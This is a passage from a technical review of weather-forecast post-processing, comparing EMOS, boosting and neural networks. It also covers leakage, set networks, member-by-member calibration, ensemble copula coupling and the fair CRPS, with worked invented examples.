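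| Hidden layer, extra predictors and embeddings | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The gains from extra predictors and from embeddings partly overlap. In the linear network trained on nine years of data, the extra predictors lower the CRPS by 0.10 without embeddings but only by 0.04 with them. Part of the larger gain came from correcting for height, since station height and model height were the most important inputs after the temperature forecast until embeddings took over their role.

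Comparing separate EMOS (0.90) with boosted EMOS (0.80) most cleanly shows what other weather variables contribute. Both are linear and local, although boosting also used the logarithmic score instead of the CRPS. The full network reaches 0.78, so in this test, adding variables to a linear equation achieved about five-sixths of the network's improvement over separate EMOS.

A hidden layer made no difference when temperature was the only forecast variable. With all the inputs, it lowered the CRPS from 0.87 to 0.78, probably in part because it let the effects of the weather inputs vary by station, as they do by construction in the boosted equations. The network was significantly better than boosting at 30% of stations and significantly worse at no more than 2%. Local methods tended to do better than the network on the coast and offshore, where errors are unusual and a shared model has few similar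 stations to learn from.

To measure how much each input mattered to the network, Rasp and Lerch shuffled one predictor at a time across all stations and dates and recorded how much the CRPS rose. Temperature, station height and model height mattered most, followed by variables related to sunshine. The spread of the temperature forecasts hardly mattered, which agrees with Jewson's finding for Heathrow. The correlation between the spread and the forecast error was only 0.15. Shuffling understates the importance of a variable that is nearly identical to another input, because the other input stays intact.

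Mlakar, Merše and Faganeli Pucer (2023) pool data even more widely in *Ensemble weather forecast post-processing with a flexible probabilistic neural network approach*, using a single network for all locations and lead times.

### Overfitting and leakage

A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in the training data. Overfitting shows up as a gap between the scores on training cases and new cases. As a network trains, its score on the training cases keeps falling, while its score on new cases levels off and then rises. Rasp and Lerch held back 20% of the training data to find this turning point, then stopped training at that point when they used the full set.

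Selecting from many candidates makes the problem worse. If 335 predictors were independent of each other and unrelated to the weather at the station, the best of them would still, by chance, have a correlation of about 0.4 with the observation over 50 independent days. Over 1,500 such days, the correlation would be about 0.08.

Boosting responds to this by selecting fewer predictors when there is less training data. In the test by Messner and colleagues, the median number of predictors rose from 8 with 50 days of data to 13 with 200, 26 with 400 and 51 with 1,500. But 8 predictors are still a lot for 50 days, and refitting them without shrinkage made the forecasts clearly worse. Boosting beat ordinary EMOS except with very short training periods.

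Leakage means that information from the test period gets into the model. It is harder to notice than overfitting because it improves the test score. It can happen in several ways:

- **Random splits.** If the test cases are random days, most of them have neighbours in the training data with nearly the same weather. If they are random pairs of station and day, the model may have seen the reading from the next town at the same hour. Holding out whole months or years prevents both.
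- **Tuning on the test year.** A researcher who tries 30 network designs and reports the one with the best test score has partly fitted the test data. Chen and colleagues avoided this by training on 2007 to 2014, choosing settings on 2015 and using 2016 only for the final test.
- **Observations from the future.** The latest reading is a legitimate predictor only if it would have arrived in time. Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, use gust readings from up to two hours after the start of the weather model. This is fair because the ensemble output takes about two hours to arrive, and they evaluate only lead times of three hours or more.
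- **AI predictors.** An AI weather model whose training data include the test year, as GraphCast's did in the comparison for 2020, supplies inputs that are better than they will be in operation.

When information from the test data leaks into training, a model usually shows a large advantage in testing that disappears in the first months of real use. An analyst can check for leakage earlier by repeating the test with a whole year held out. If the most flexible model's skill drops much more than that of EMOS, the original split probably leaked.

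### What the mean and spread leave out

All the models above reduce the ensemble to summaries. Consider two invented five-member ensembles of wind gusts, in metres per second:

- A: 9, 11, 12, 13, 15
- B: 11, 11, 11, 11, 16

Both ensembles have a mean of 12 and a variance S² of 5. A forecaster using the normal distribution N(12, 5) would give both a 6% chance of gusts above 15.5. But no member of A exceeds that value, while one in five members of B does. A looks like a day of moderate uncertainty, whereas B looks like a quiet day with a small chance of a storm.

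The simplest way to keep this information is to sort the members by value and use them all as predictors. Sorting replaces the arbitrary member numbers with ranks, so each coefficient always applies to the same rank, such as the highest value. But neighbouring sorted values are strongly correlated, and 50 members with 18 variables each would give 900 predictors.

The number of members also matters. In a sample from a normal distribution, the lowest of 11 members is on average 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 51 about 2.3, so a regression trained on sorted 11-member reforecasts can't be applied directly to the 51-member live ensemble. Using fixed quantiles, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, largely solves this and reduces the number of inputs.

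Sorting each variable separately loses the information about which values occurred together in the same member. Suppose three of six members are clear and three overcast, and three are calm and three windy. Conditions favor frost in half the members if the clear ones are also calm, but in none if the clear ones are windy. The sorted cloud and wind values, and their means and spreads, are the same in both cases.

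### Networks that take a set of members

A permutation-invariant network takes the members as an unordered set and gives the same output however they are numbered. The simplest design, set pooling, has three stages:

1. **Encode.** A small network E turns each member into a list of features. The input can be all the variables of that member together, so links between cloud and wind are kept. Every member goes through the same network.
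2. **Pool.** Average each feature over the members.
3. **Decode.** A second network D turns the averages, along with station information, into the parameters of the predictive distribution.

The parameters are D[(1/m) Σᵢ E(xᵢ)]. Relabelling the members only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the result stays the same. The table shows three possible features for the two gust ensembles.

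| Feature of each member | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| x | 12 | 12 |
| x² | 148 | 148 |
| max(0, x − 14) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The averages of x and x² determine the mean and variance, so EMOS amounts to set pooling with these two features fixed in advance. The third feature has the same form as a node in a hidden layer and distinguishes A from B. A set network learns from the data which features are useful.

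Set pooling encodes each member separately. A set transformer adds a step before pooling that combines information across members. For each member i, it calculates a weight aᵢⱼ for every member j, based on how well their features match, and adds the weighted sum of all members' features to those of member i. The network can then represent, for example, whether a member is an outlier or belongs to a cluster. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of members, which is manageable for 50 members.

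Both designs accept any number of members, because an average over 11 members estimates the same quantity as an average over 51. Some set transformers output a corrected version of each member instead of a distribution.

### Do the individual members help?

In 2018, Rasp and Lerch suggested that networks might use the whole ensemble, but expected this to require longer training periods than they had. A comparison accepted for publication in 2024 tested the idea with set pooling and set transformers. It covered wind gusts in Germany, using the same regional ensemble as the boosting test, and temperature at stations across Europe. The summary network in the table is a distributional regression network that uses ensemble means and spreads.

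| Mean CRPS | German gusts, 6 hours (m/s) | European temperature, 24 hours (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| EMOS | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Network on summaries | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Networks on all members | 0.79 to 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.67 |

The summary network beat EMOS by 10% for gusts and 18% for temperature. Keeping all the ensemble members changed the score by about 1% in either direction, which is within rounding error.

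For temperature, the networks were trained on 11-member reforecasts, and the tests included live forecasts with 51 members. The change in ensemble size makes the test demanding, because a network trained on 11 members gives the spread and shape less weight than a 51-member ensemble would justify. EMOS does the same with its spread coefficient d.

The researchers then examined which aspects of an ensemble the networks used. Ordinary shuffling replaces a whole ensemble with one from another day, so it can't separate the effect of the mean from that of the spread or shape. They therefore used conditional permutation, which exchanges ensembles only between cases that agree in a chosen summary statistic. Swapping ensembles with nearly the same mean scrambles everything except the mean. If the CRPS hardly rises, the network was using little besides the mean. Exchanging ensembles like A and B, which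 agree in both mean and variance, tests whether the network uses the shape.

Although the networks had access to all the information in the ensemble members, the analysis found that a few features of each ensemble contain most of what is relevant, so simple summaries were nearly sufficient.

Sampling noise is one likely reason. Skewness, the usual measure of asymmetry, is zero for a normal distribution, but in a sample of 11 members it varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.66. The standard deviation is 0.51 with 20 members and 0.33 with 51. A small ensemble can easily look lopsided when the underlying distribution is symmetric, so a network does best by mostly ignoring the shape. Other variables may also already contain the information. If a storm may or may not arrive, the forecasts of pressure and upper winds are also unusual that day.

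Member detail could also help on rare days without changing average scores much, as the spread does. If it improved the CRPS by 20% on one day in 50 and had no effect on the others, the average would improve by about 0.4%, or somewhat more if those days have large errors.

### What explains the gap between EMOS and the networks

The 10% or 18% cannot all be credited to the extra variables, because the networks also allow nonlinear responses and learn from all stations together. Pooling the stations can give the networks far more training data. In one set-up described by Primo and colleagues (2026), each EMOS model had 585 training cases on average, each boosted model 3,243 and each network about 564,000. EMOS was also limited in that set-up to data from after a change of weather model.

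The linear tests give a better idea of what the variables contribute. Adding them lowered the CRPS for German gusts by 4.5%, or by 10% with area statistics. For German temperature, it lowered the CRPS by 11% with nine years of training data and by 6% with one year. One can't subtract these figures from the 10% and 18% in the comparison with set networks, because the lead times and years differ. But they show that a good part of the gain is available without a network if each station has several years of data.

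Other studies also found that extra variables help. In *Statistical and machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, Schulz and Lerch (2021) found that methods using only gust forecasts lowered the CRPS by up to 40% compared with the raw ensemble, and that methods using more variables did substantially better. In *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, Jobst (2024) combined boosting with a more flexible predictive distribution for temperature at 280 German stations. This distribution is a weighted sum of simpler ones, one for each group of exchangeable members. The new distribution alone improved the forecasts slightly, while adding selected variables made them significantly better than those from all the other methods tested.

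Individual members can be worth using when they come from distinct models. In one test on such an ensemble, a distributional regression network had the lowest CRPS when it used the separate members instead of their mean and standard deviation, and up to 48 hours ahead it also had the flattest rank histogram. This is consistent with the results for exchangeable members, because here the network could learn which model was reliable, as a regression with separate coefficients does. A permutation-invariant network would have discarded that information.

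For exchangeable members, the evidence comes mainly from two variables and from ensembles of 11 to 51 members. Rain may be different, since the fraction of dry members is already known to be useful. Lerch and colleagues still list the value of individual members as an open question. Their archive of 12 years of 20-member forecasts, which includes hourly rainfall, would be a good dataset for testing it.

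## Correcting each member and keeping an ensemble

EMOS and its extensions replace the ensemble with a distribution for one place and time. Some users, such as flood forecasters who run a river model once per member, need corrected members instead. The quickest way to produce them is to fit a correction for a deterministic run and apply it to every member.

### One correction for every member

Subtracting a constant bias from every member leaves the spread unchanged. Applying a regression line a + bx to each member multiplies the ensemble's standard deviation by b, which is usually below one because part of any unusual forecast is model error. At the invented station with a = 1.0 and b = 0.75, the five forecasts between 14.6 and 15.3 °C would fall to between 11.95 and 12.48 °C. Their standard deviation would fall from 0.27 to 0.21 °C, although the ensemble was already far too narrow.

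The same correction can also spoil a perfect ensemble. Suppose each day's weather has a predictable part s. Each of 50 members is s plus its own random noise, and the observation y is s plus noise of the same kind. If s and each noise term have a standard deviation of 1, regressing y on a single member gives a slope of 0.5.

| | Raw ensemble | Every member multiplied by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of one member | 1.41 | 1.22 |
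| RMSE of the ensemble mean | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Spread-error ratio | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Mean CRPS | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Applying the slope of 0.5 to every member makes each one more accurate on its own but makes the ensemble much worse. That slope is right for a single run, because half of the run's variance is noise. The mean of 50 members contains hardly any noise, so its best slope is 0.98, and the spread should not shrink at all.

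The damage is small when the noise is small compared with the signal. If s varies with a standard deviation of 5 °C and the members scatter around it by 1 °C, the slope is 0.96 and the spread shrinks by only 4%. Temperature forecasts a few days ahead are closer to this case.

### A network trained on one member

Inoue and Kawabata (2025), in *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction*, tried this approach on the Japan Meteorological Agency's 51-member global ensemble. They used a convolutional neural network, which applies small filters across a map to pick up spatial patterns. The network takes one member's forecast for central Japan on a 40-kilometre grid and produces a corrected temperature map on a 5-kilometre grid. Its inputs are temperature at the surface and at three levels above it, sea-level pressure and the two components of the surface wind.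 They trained the network on data from 2017 to 2020 and tested it on 2022, with lead times of up to 132 hours.

They trained three versions of the network, one on the control run, one on the tenth perturbed member and one on the ensemble mean, and applied each to all 51 members. Correction lowered the control run's RMSE by 1.2 K (46%) and the ensemble's CRPS by about 0.8 K (47%). The three versions did not differ significantly.

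The spread shrank by only 0.1 to 0.2 K. Since the error fell far more, the ratio of spread to error moved closer to one. Inoue and Kawabata attribute this to the network mainly removing errors that all members share, such as those caused by the coarse terrain. The raw ensemble was too cold in the mountains and too warm on the plains, and the network greatly reduced both biases. Height alone does not account for the gain. In one 84-hour forecast, a standard height adjustment lowered the control run's RMSE from 2.9 to 2.3 K, while the network lowered it to 1.4 K.

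These results support the method where shared local errors dominate. They don't show that it can replace EMOS, because it was compared only with the raw ensemble and corrected deterministic runs. The network processes one run at a time, so it has no direct way to widen an ensemble that is too narrow. On 30 June 2022, when temperatures passed 39 °C, the ensemble from 78 hours earlier was far too cool. The correction improved its CRPS from 3.19 to 2.62 K but reduced its spread from 0.93 to 0.84 K.

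### Member-by-member calibration

The remedy is to give the ensemble mean and the deviations from it separate coefficients. Member-by-member calibration replaces xᵢ with

x̃ᵢ = a + bx̄ + c(xᵢ − x̄).

Here a and b correct the centre, and c stretches or shrinks the deviations from it. (In EMOS, c is instead a constant variance.) Setting c = b gives the single-run correction again.

The same five members have a mean of 15.0 °C and typical past errors of 1.5 °C. In this example, a = 1.5, b = 0.9 and c = 5.

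| Raw member (°C) | a + bxᵢ | Member-by-member |
|---|---|---|
| 14.6 | 14.64 | 13.0 |
| 14.9 | 14.91 | 14.5 |
| 15.0 | 15.00 | 15.0 |
| 15.2 | 15.18 | 16.0 |
| 15.3 | 15.27 | 16.5 |

Both corrections centre the ensemble on 15.0 °C. The first reduces the standard deviation to 0.25 °C. The second stretches the ensemble, raising the standard deviation to 1.37 °C, which gives a spread-error ratio of 1 for errors of 1.5 °C. If the observed temperature is 16.5 °C, the CRPS is 0.82 °C for the stretched ensemble and 1.36 °C for the raw one.

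Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem (2014), in *Ensemble post‐processing using member‐by‐member approaches*, fitted such corrections by maximum likelihood and found that adjusting the spread helped only under two conditions. The members' total variance over many days must match that of the observations, and the ensemble variance must match the squared error of the mean. For a large ensemble, these two conditions determine the coefficients:

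b = r σᵧ/σₓ̄ and c² = σᵧ²(1 − r²)/(mean of S²),

where σₓ̄ is the standard deviation of the ensemble mean over many days and r is its correlation with the observations. So b is the ordinary regression slope on the ensemble mean, and c is the ratio of the remaining error to the typical spread. If the regression leaves an error of 2.18 °C and the typical spread is 1.2 °C, c is 1.8.

The tests used simple chaotic systems instead of real forecasts. Correcting the spread improved the CRPS much more than correcting the mean did, and the method did at least as well as EMOS.

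A constant c stretches tight and wide ensembles by the same factor, which is often wrong for the same reasons that EMOS uses two coefficients for the width. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* therefore replaces c with c + d/MD, where MD is the mean absolute difference between members. The corrected ensemble's MD is then c times the raw MD, plus d. With c = 0.8 and d = 1.0, an ensemble with an MD of 0.27 °C is stretched by a factor of 4.5, and one with an MD of 1.6 °C by a factor of 1.4.

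That study used a German ensemble with four groups of five members, each group driven by a different global model. When all members shared one set of coefficients, traces of the groups remained in the calibration. Giving each group its own b and d added six parameters and improved the forecasts substantially, but the fit took about 17 times as long. In EMOS, initial experiments suggested that accounting for the groups made the forecasts worse.

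According to ECMWF, the Belgian weather service chose member-by-member calibration for minimum and maximum temperature and wind gusts at its stations. Its forecasters knew that the raw temperature forecasts were biased near the coast and in the hilly south. Researchers still use the formula as a starting point for new work, such as the temperature method that Oghbaei and Arsenault (2026) presented to ECMWF's users in *A Novel Member-By-Member Postprocessing Framework for Ensemble Temperature Forecasts*.

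Because the correction is linear, a lopsided or two-peaked ensemble keeps its shape. This is an advantage if the shape is real and a drawback if it comes from sampling noise. The method also works poorly near zero. Stretching wind speeds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres per second around their mean by a factor of 2 would produce a speed of −1. If every member is dry, stretching can't make any of them wet.

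### Why users want members

A separate distribution for each place doesn't describe how the places vary together. Suppose tomorrow's temperature has the distribution N(3, 2²) in each of two towns, and an energy company needs the chance that the average of the two temperatures is below freezing. If the correlation between the towns is 0.8, the chance is 5.7%, but a company that treats them as independent would calculate 1.7%.

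The same problem arises with several hours or variables. Flood forecasters need to predict rain over a whole basin for several days, and road maintenance crews need to know whether rain and frost will coincide. A raw ensemble contains these links because each member is one run of the model, with consistent weather across the map. Drawing values independently from the corrected distributions destroys these links.

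Member-by-member calibration keeps the members in the same order as long as the stretch factor is positive, so the warmest member at a station is still the warmest after correction. The rank correlations between places, times and variables therefore stay the same, even if the forecaster fits the correction separately for each place, time and variable.

### Ensemble copula coupling

Ensemble copula coupling (ECC) produces members from separately fitted distributions, whatever method the forecaster used to fit them. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting describe three steps:

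1. Fit a calibrated distribution for each place, time and variable, for example with EMOS.
2. Take m values from each distribution, where m is the number of raw members. The recommended choice is the quantiles at 1/(m + 1), 2/(m + 1), …, m/(m + 1).
3. Give the values to the members in the order of the raw forecasts. The member that was lowest at a site gets the lowest corrected value there, and so on.

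In an invented example, a three-member ensemble forecasts temperature at two sites. EMOS produces the distributions N(6, 2²) for site A and N(1, 3²) for site B. The quantiles at 25%, 50% and 75% are 4.7, 6.0 and 7.3 °C for A, and −1.0, 1.0 and 3.0 °C for B.

| Member | Raw A (rank) | Raw B (rank) | Corrected A | Corrected B | Average of corrected A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (1) | 1 (1) | 4.7 | −1.0 | 1.9 |
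| 2 | 7 (3) | 3 (2) | 7.3 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 5 (2) | 4 (3) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The averages range from 1.9 to 4.5 °C. If the forecaster had instead paired the warmest value at A with the coldest at B, the averages would range only from 3.2 to 3.9 °C, even though the values at each site would be the same.

The theory behind the method is Sklar's theorem, which states that any joint distribution can take the form

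F(y₁, …, y_L) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_L(y_L)).

F₁ to F_L are the distributions of the individual quantities, and the copula C describes only how those quantities depend on each other. ECC takes C from the ranks of the raw ensemble. A statistical model of C would be infeasible for a full forecast, because five variables on a 500 × 500 grid, with ten levels and 72 lead times, make 900 million quantities. Ranking the members is easy for any number of quantities.

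One variant of ECC turns out to be member-by-member calibration. Instead of fixed quantiles, it fits a normal distribution to the raw members and moves each member to the same percentile of the corrected distribution. If that is N(μ, σ²), the result is

x̃ᵢ = μ + (σ/S)(xᵢ − x̄).

A forecaster who already uses normal EMOS can therefore produce corrected members with one extra line of code.

Schefzik and colleagues tested ECC on 48-hour ECMWF forecasts for Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg over one year. They used the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once by replacing absolute differences with distances between vectors.

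| Mean energy score, three cities together | Temperature (°C) | Pressure (hPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.342 | 1.478 |
| Separate BMA, independent draws | 1.929 | 1.473 |
| ECC with fixed quantiles | 1.927 | 1.428 |
| ECC with random draws | 1.945 | 1.454 |
| ECC with matched percentiles | 1.934 | 1.442 |

For pressure, restoring the links improved the score by 3%, nine times the improvement from the separate corrections. For temperature it made no difference, because the cities are 250 to 400 kilometres apart and their temperature errors are almost unrelated. At shorter distances the links matter for temperature too. On a map of 1,221 grid boxes, independent draws produced speckled fields that would not occur on a real night, and ECC restored the smooth patterns.

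ECC can't produce more members than the raw ensemble has, and it relies on the raw ensemble to capture the dependence between places, times and variables correctly. Vannitsem and colleagues note that it works less well when the raw spread is small. If several members forecast no rain, their ranks are tied, and the forecaster must break the ties at random. ECC also assumes that members are exchangeable, which isn't true of some regional ensembles. *COBASE* (2025), which proposes a newer reordering method, uses one such ensemble from Austria.

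The main alternative, the Schaake shuffle, takes the order from past observations. Its links come from real weather, but in the standard version they don't depend on today's forecast. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) tested versions of both methods on links between lead times and found that they generally improved substantially on separately calibrated forecasts. Chen and colleagues conclude from several comparisons that no method is consistently best and that the differences are mostly minor. They train a neural network to output joint samples directly, so other weather variables can also influence the links. This method did significantly better than the reordering methods for temperature and wind speed in Germany.

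### Training on a small ensemble, forecasting with a large one

Reforecasts usually have fewer members than the live ensemble. This affects even EMOS, because its spread coefficient d should be smaller when S² is computed from fewer members. In the earlier simulation, d was 0.24 with 11 members and 0.61 with 51.

A forecaster can correct for the difference. If the members are independent and normal, the training data give the dilution factor for m members as

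λ = 1 − 2 × (mean of S⁴)/[(m + 1) × variance of S²],

and the factor for a live ensemble of M members is

λ′ = 1/[1 + (1/λ − 1)(m − 1)/(M − 1)].

To adapt d to the larger ensemble, the forecaster multiplies it by λ′/λ, here about 2.5, and then lowers c by the average S² times the increase in d to keep the average variance the same. If the average S² is 1, c falls from 0.76 to 0.39. For forecasts several weeks ahead, the slope b should rise too.

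Leaving the coefficients unchanged wastes some of the information in the live ensemble but does little harm. A method that outputs members and is trained by scoring them can have a more serious problem.

### The fair CRPS

The usual CRPS for an ensemble treats its members as the complete forecast distribution. In *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, Ferro shows that this favours ensembles that are too narrow. If the observations follow N(0, 1) and the members are independent draws from N(0, α²), the expected score is best at α = 0.38 with two members, 0.63 with four, 0.79 with eight and 0.96 with 50.

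The fair CRPS removes this effect by changing one divisor:

fair CRPS = (1/m) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − 1/[2m(m − 1)] Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The double sum contains m zeros, one for each member compared with itself, and dividing by m(m − 1) instead of m² leaves them out of the average. For the stretched five-member ensemble above, this lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.65 °C. The expected fair CRPS is lowest when the members come from the same distribution as the observation, and it does not depend on m. Both properties make it an attractive loss function for training on small ensembles.

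They hold only if the members are independent draws from one distribution, given the day's starting conditions. The second term estimates how far apart two independent draws would be, so the estimate is wrong if the members influence each other. Ferro proves that no single useful score is fair for every kind of dependence, and that for some kinds no useful fair score exists.

Inoue and Kawabata's network corrects each member without using the others, so it satisfies this assumption as well as the raw ensemble does. Member-by-member calibration does not, because every corrected member contains the ensemble mean x̄ and therefore a little of every other member's noise.

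### How the fair score can inflate the spread

*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods…* (Roberts, 2026) works out the consequences for the idealised ensemble at the start of this section, in which s and all the noise terms have a standard deviation of 1. That ensemble is perfectly reliable, so the right coefficients are a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, and its fair CRPS is 0.564 for any number of members. The table shows the results of fitting member-by-member calibration by minimising the expected fair CRPS. The last column, calculated from the same model, gives the score when those coefficients are applied to a very large ensemble.

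| Members in training | b | c | Spread-error ratio | Fair CRPS in training | CRPS with a very large ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.37 | 2.45 | 0.446 | 0.725 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 0.556 | 0.573 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.564 | 0.565 |

With three members, the correction appears to improve a perfect forecast by 21%, but it makes a large ensemble 29% worse. With ten members, the apparent gain is 1.5% and the loss for a large ensemble is 1.6%. More training days don't help, because these coefficients are already the ones for unlimited data. Testing on new dates doesn't reveal the problem either if the test ensemble has the same size.

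The cause is the shared mean. If one member lies above x̄, the others must lie below it on average. When c is larger than b, the correction exaggerates this opposition and makes the corrected members negatively correlated. In the example, the correlation between two members on a given day is −0.43 with three members and −0.05 with ten. Negatively correlated members are further apart on average than independent draws from the same distribution would be, and this extra distance improves the score.

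Roberts's formulas imply that in this model the spread-error ratio after fitting depends only on the number of members:

R = √{m(m + 1)/[(m − 1)(m − 2)]}.

The ratio is 1.21 for the 11 members of a reforecast, and no solution exists for two members. The ratio is the same if the raw ensemble is underdispersed, so the fit overshoots then too.

Fitting with the ordinary CRPS gives a spread-error ratio of 1 but makes the members' total variance too small, at 90% of the observed variance with ten members and 69% with three. Roberts considers this a defensible compromise when the ensemble has at least ten members and the signal is predictable. For forecasts several weeks ahead, neither score gives acceptable results with a small ensemble.

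Dependence between members doesn't bias the score in EMOS or the distributional regression network, because both use the members only as predictors and minimise the closed-form CRPS of the distribution they output. ECC can then turn that distribution into members.

### The same effect in a transformer

Roberts found the same pattern in an ensemble transformer, a network that adjusts each member's map using a weighted combination of all the members. He trained it with the fair CRPS on nine-member ECMWF reforecasts of weekly mean temperature for the six weeks ahead, covering 1959 to 2017.

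For later years, the ensemble spread was about 1.2 times the error, close to the 1.27 that the formula gives for nine members. When he trained the network on three members drawn at random from the nine, the ratio of spread to error reached 2.8, and the error of the ensemble mean rose to about ten times that of the raw forecasts. The fair CRPS nevertheless looked much better than it did with all nine members.

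Roberts then applied the nine-member network to forecasts with 100 members. Most of its benefit came from removing biases, and that part remained. To isolate the rest of the benefit, he compared anomalies, which are departures from each forecast system's own long-run average. With nine members, the network appeared to improve the anomalies significantly from week two to week six. With 100 members, this improvement disappeared, and the corrected anomalies seemed worse than the raw ones. The 100-member test covered only 24 start dates, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the theory does predict a loss.

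His alternative, the trajectory transformer, combines information across the six weeks of one member but never across members, so the members stay independent and the fair CRPS remains fair. Training on three or nine members gave almost the same results, as did forecasting with nine or 100.

The network corrects each member without using the values of the others, so it can't respond directly to an unusually wide or narrow ensemble. Apart from removing the bias, it improved the CRPS little, and it made the week-one anomalies slightly worse. Roberts presents it as a proof of concept, not as a method ready for operational use.

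A simpler solution for member-by-member calibration is to choose b and c so that the total variance and the spread-error ratio are both right, using estimates that allow for ensemble size. *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) develops such estimates. In the idealised case, they give b = 1 and c = 1 for any number of members. The equation is then slightly less accurate for a ten-member forecast than it could be, but it suits an ensemble of any size.

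### Checks before moving to a larger ensemble

A forecaster who has trained a model on a small ensemble can find most of these problems before using it on a larger one.

1. Replace one member with a member from another date and run the correction again. If the other corrected members change, the method couples them, and a fair CRPS from a small ensemble is not reliable evidence of skill.
2. Correct the same live forecasts twice, once using all the members and once using a random subset of the training size. A gain that appears only in the subset isn't real. Use the same dates for both, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole months.
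3. At both sizes, compute the spread-error ratio and the ratio of the members' total variance to that of the observations. Both should be close to 1. This check is needed even with a large ensemble, because in some networks the coupling may not fade as members are added.
4. For uses that involve several places or hours, compare the spread and error of the quantity the user needs, such as the average over a river basin. A method can be calibrated at every station and still get the average wrong.
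5. If no archive of larger ensembles exists, train on five of the 11 reforecast members and test on all 11. A correction that changes noticeably between five and 11 members should not go straight to 51.

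## Choosing the distribution, the loss and the training data

After choosing the predictors, a forecaster has to choose the shape of the distribution, the score that the fit minimises and the past cases used for training. The right choices depend on the weather variable. *Calibration of ECMWF forecasts* (Richardson and colleagues, 2015) applied EMOS at 3,000 to 4,000 stations worldwide, using a different distribution for each of four variables. The best training period was one year for wind, two for temperature and five for rain and cloud cover.

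### A distribution for each variable

Most forecasters start with the normal distribution for temperature. It is symmetric, has only two parameters and has a closed-form CRPS. If its tails prove too light, a logistic or Student's t distribution can replace it, with the same kind of equations for location and scale. Student's t has a third parameter, the degrees of freedom. Its tails are heavy when this parameter is small and become lighter as it increases, until the distribution is practically normal.

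Wind speed can't be negative. On a calm day, N(2, 2²) in metres per second would put 16% of the probability below zero. The truncated normal distribution cuts off this part and scales up the rest:

f(y) = φ((y − μ)/σ) / [σ Φ(μ/σ)] for y ≥ 0.

On this day the truncated distribution has a mean of 2.6 metres per second, although μ is 2. At a sheltered station μ can even be negative, so a and b are harder to interpret as a simple bias correction. On a windy day truncation removes almost nothing, and the distribution is practically normal.

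Other options for wind include the gamma, log-normal and generalized extreme value (GEV) distributions, which are skewed and can assign gales a higher probability. Richardson and colleagues got their best results with a truncated normal distribution for the square root of wind speed. Squaring the values afterwards gives a skewed distribution for the speed itself. If the root has the distribution N(2, 0.5²), the median speed is 4.0 metres per second, and the 5% and 95% quantiles are 1.4 and 8.0.

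Rain needs a probability for exactly zero, which truncation can't provide. Censoring does, by moving all the probability below zero to zero itself. Scheuerer's rainfall model, which *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* uses as a baseline, censors a GEV distribution. Its distribution function for y ≥ 0 is

G(y) = exp{−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

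where ξ sets the weight of the upper tail, and the chance of a dry day is G(0). The ensemble enters through the mean m of the uncensored distribution and through its scale:

m = α₀ + α₁x̄ + α₂p₀ and σ = β₀ + β₁MD,

where p₀ is the fraction of dry members and MD is the mean absolute difference between members. The location then follows from μ = m − σ[Γ(1 − ξ) − 1]/ξ, where Γ is the gamma function.

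The two rain ensembles from earlier have members of 0, 0, 5, 5 and 5 mm on one day and 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 and 7.8 mm on the other. Both have a mean of 3 mm and nearly the same variance. With invented coefficients α₀ = 0.5, α₁ = 0.8, α₂ = −2, β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 0.8 and ξ = 0.2, the chance of a dry day is 35% on the first day and 15% on the second.

Total cloud cover often takes one of two exact values, clear sky or overcast sky, so Richardson and colleagues gave each its own probability and used a continuous distribution for the values in between.

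### Keeping the variance positive

An optimiser that can choose any values for c and d in σ² = c + dS² may try a negative variance, for which the score doesn't exist. Many programs avoid this by writing

μ = a + b²x̄ and σ² = c² + d²S².

The optimiser can then search over all real numbers. The slope b² can't be negative either, which is sensible for a forecast of the same variable. The derivative of d²S² with respect to d is 2dS², which is zero at d = 0, so a gradient-based search that starts there leaves d at zero even if the spread is useful. The starting value of d must therefore be non-zero.

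Modeling log σ instead also guarantees a positive σ and lets the coefficients have either sign, which is convenient with many predictors. The three rules in the table agree at S = 1 and S = 2 but differ widely elsewhere.

| Rule | σ at S = 0.1 | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 4 | S = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ² = 1 + 1.2S² | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| log σ linear in S | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 44 |
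| log σ linear in log S | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6.3 |

If log σ is linear in the ensemble spread S, one day of exceptional spread can produce an unrealistically wide forecast. If log σ is linear in log S instead, the forecast becomes very narrow when the members agree closely. The choice matters little within the usual range of spread. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) tried both versions in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* and found no difference in performance.

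### Minimum CRPS or maximum likelihood

In the 2005 Washington study, maximum likelihood gave wider intervals than minimum CRPS. Later work traced such differences to the assumed distribution. Suppose the errors e are centred on zero and the forecaster fits a normal distribution with constant width. Maximum likelihood sets σ² to the average of e². Minimum CRPS instead chooses the σ for which

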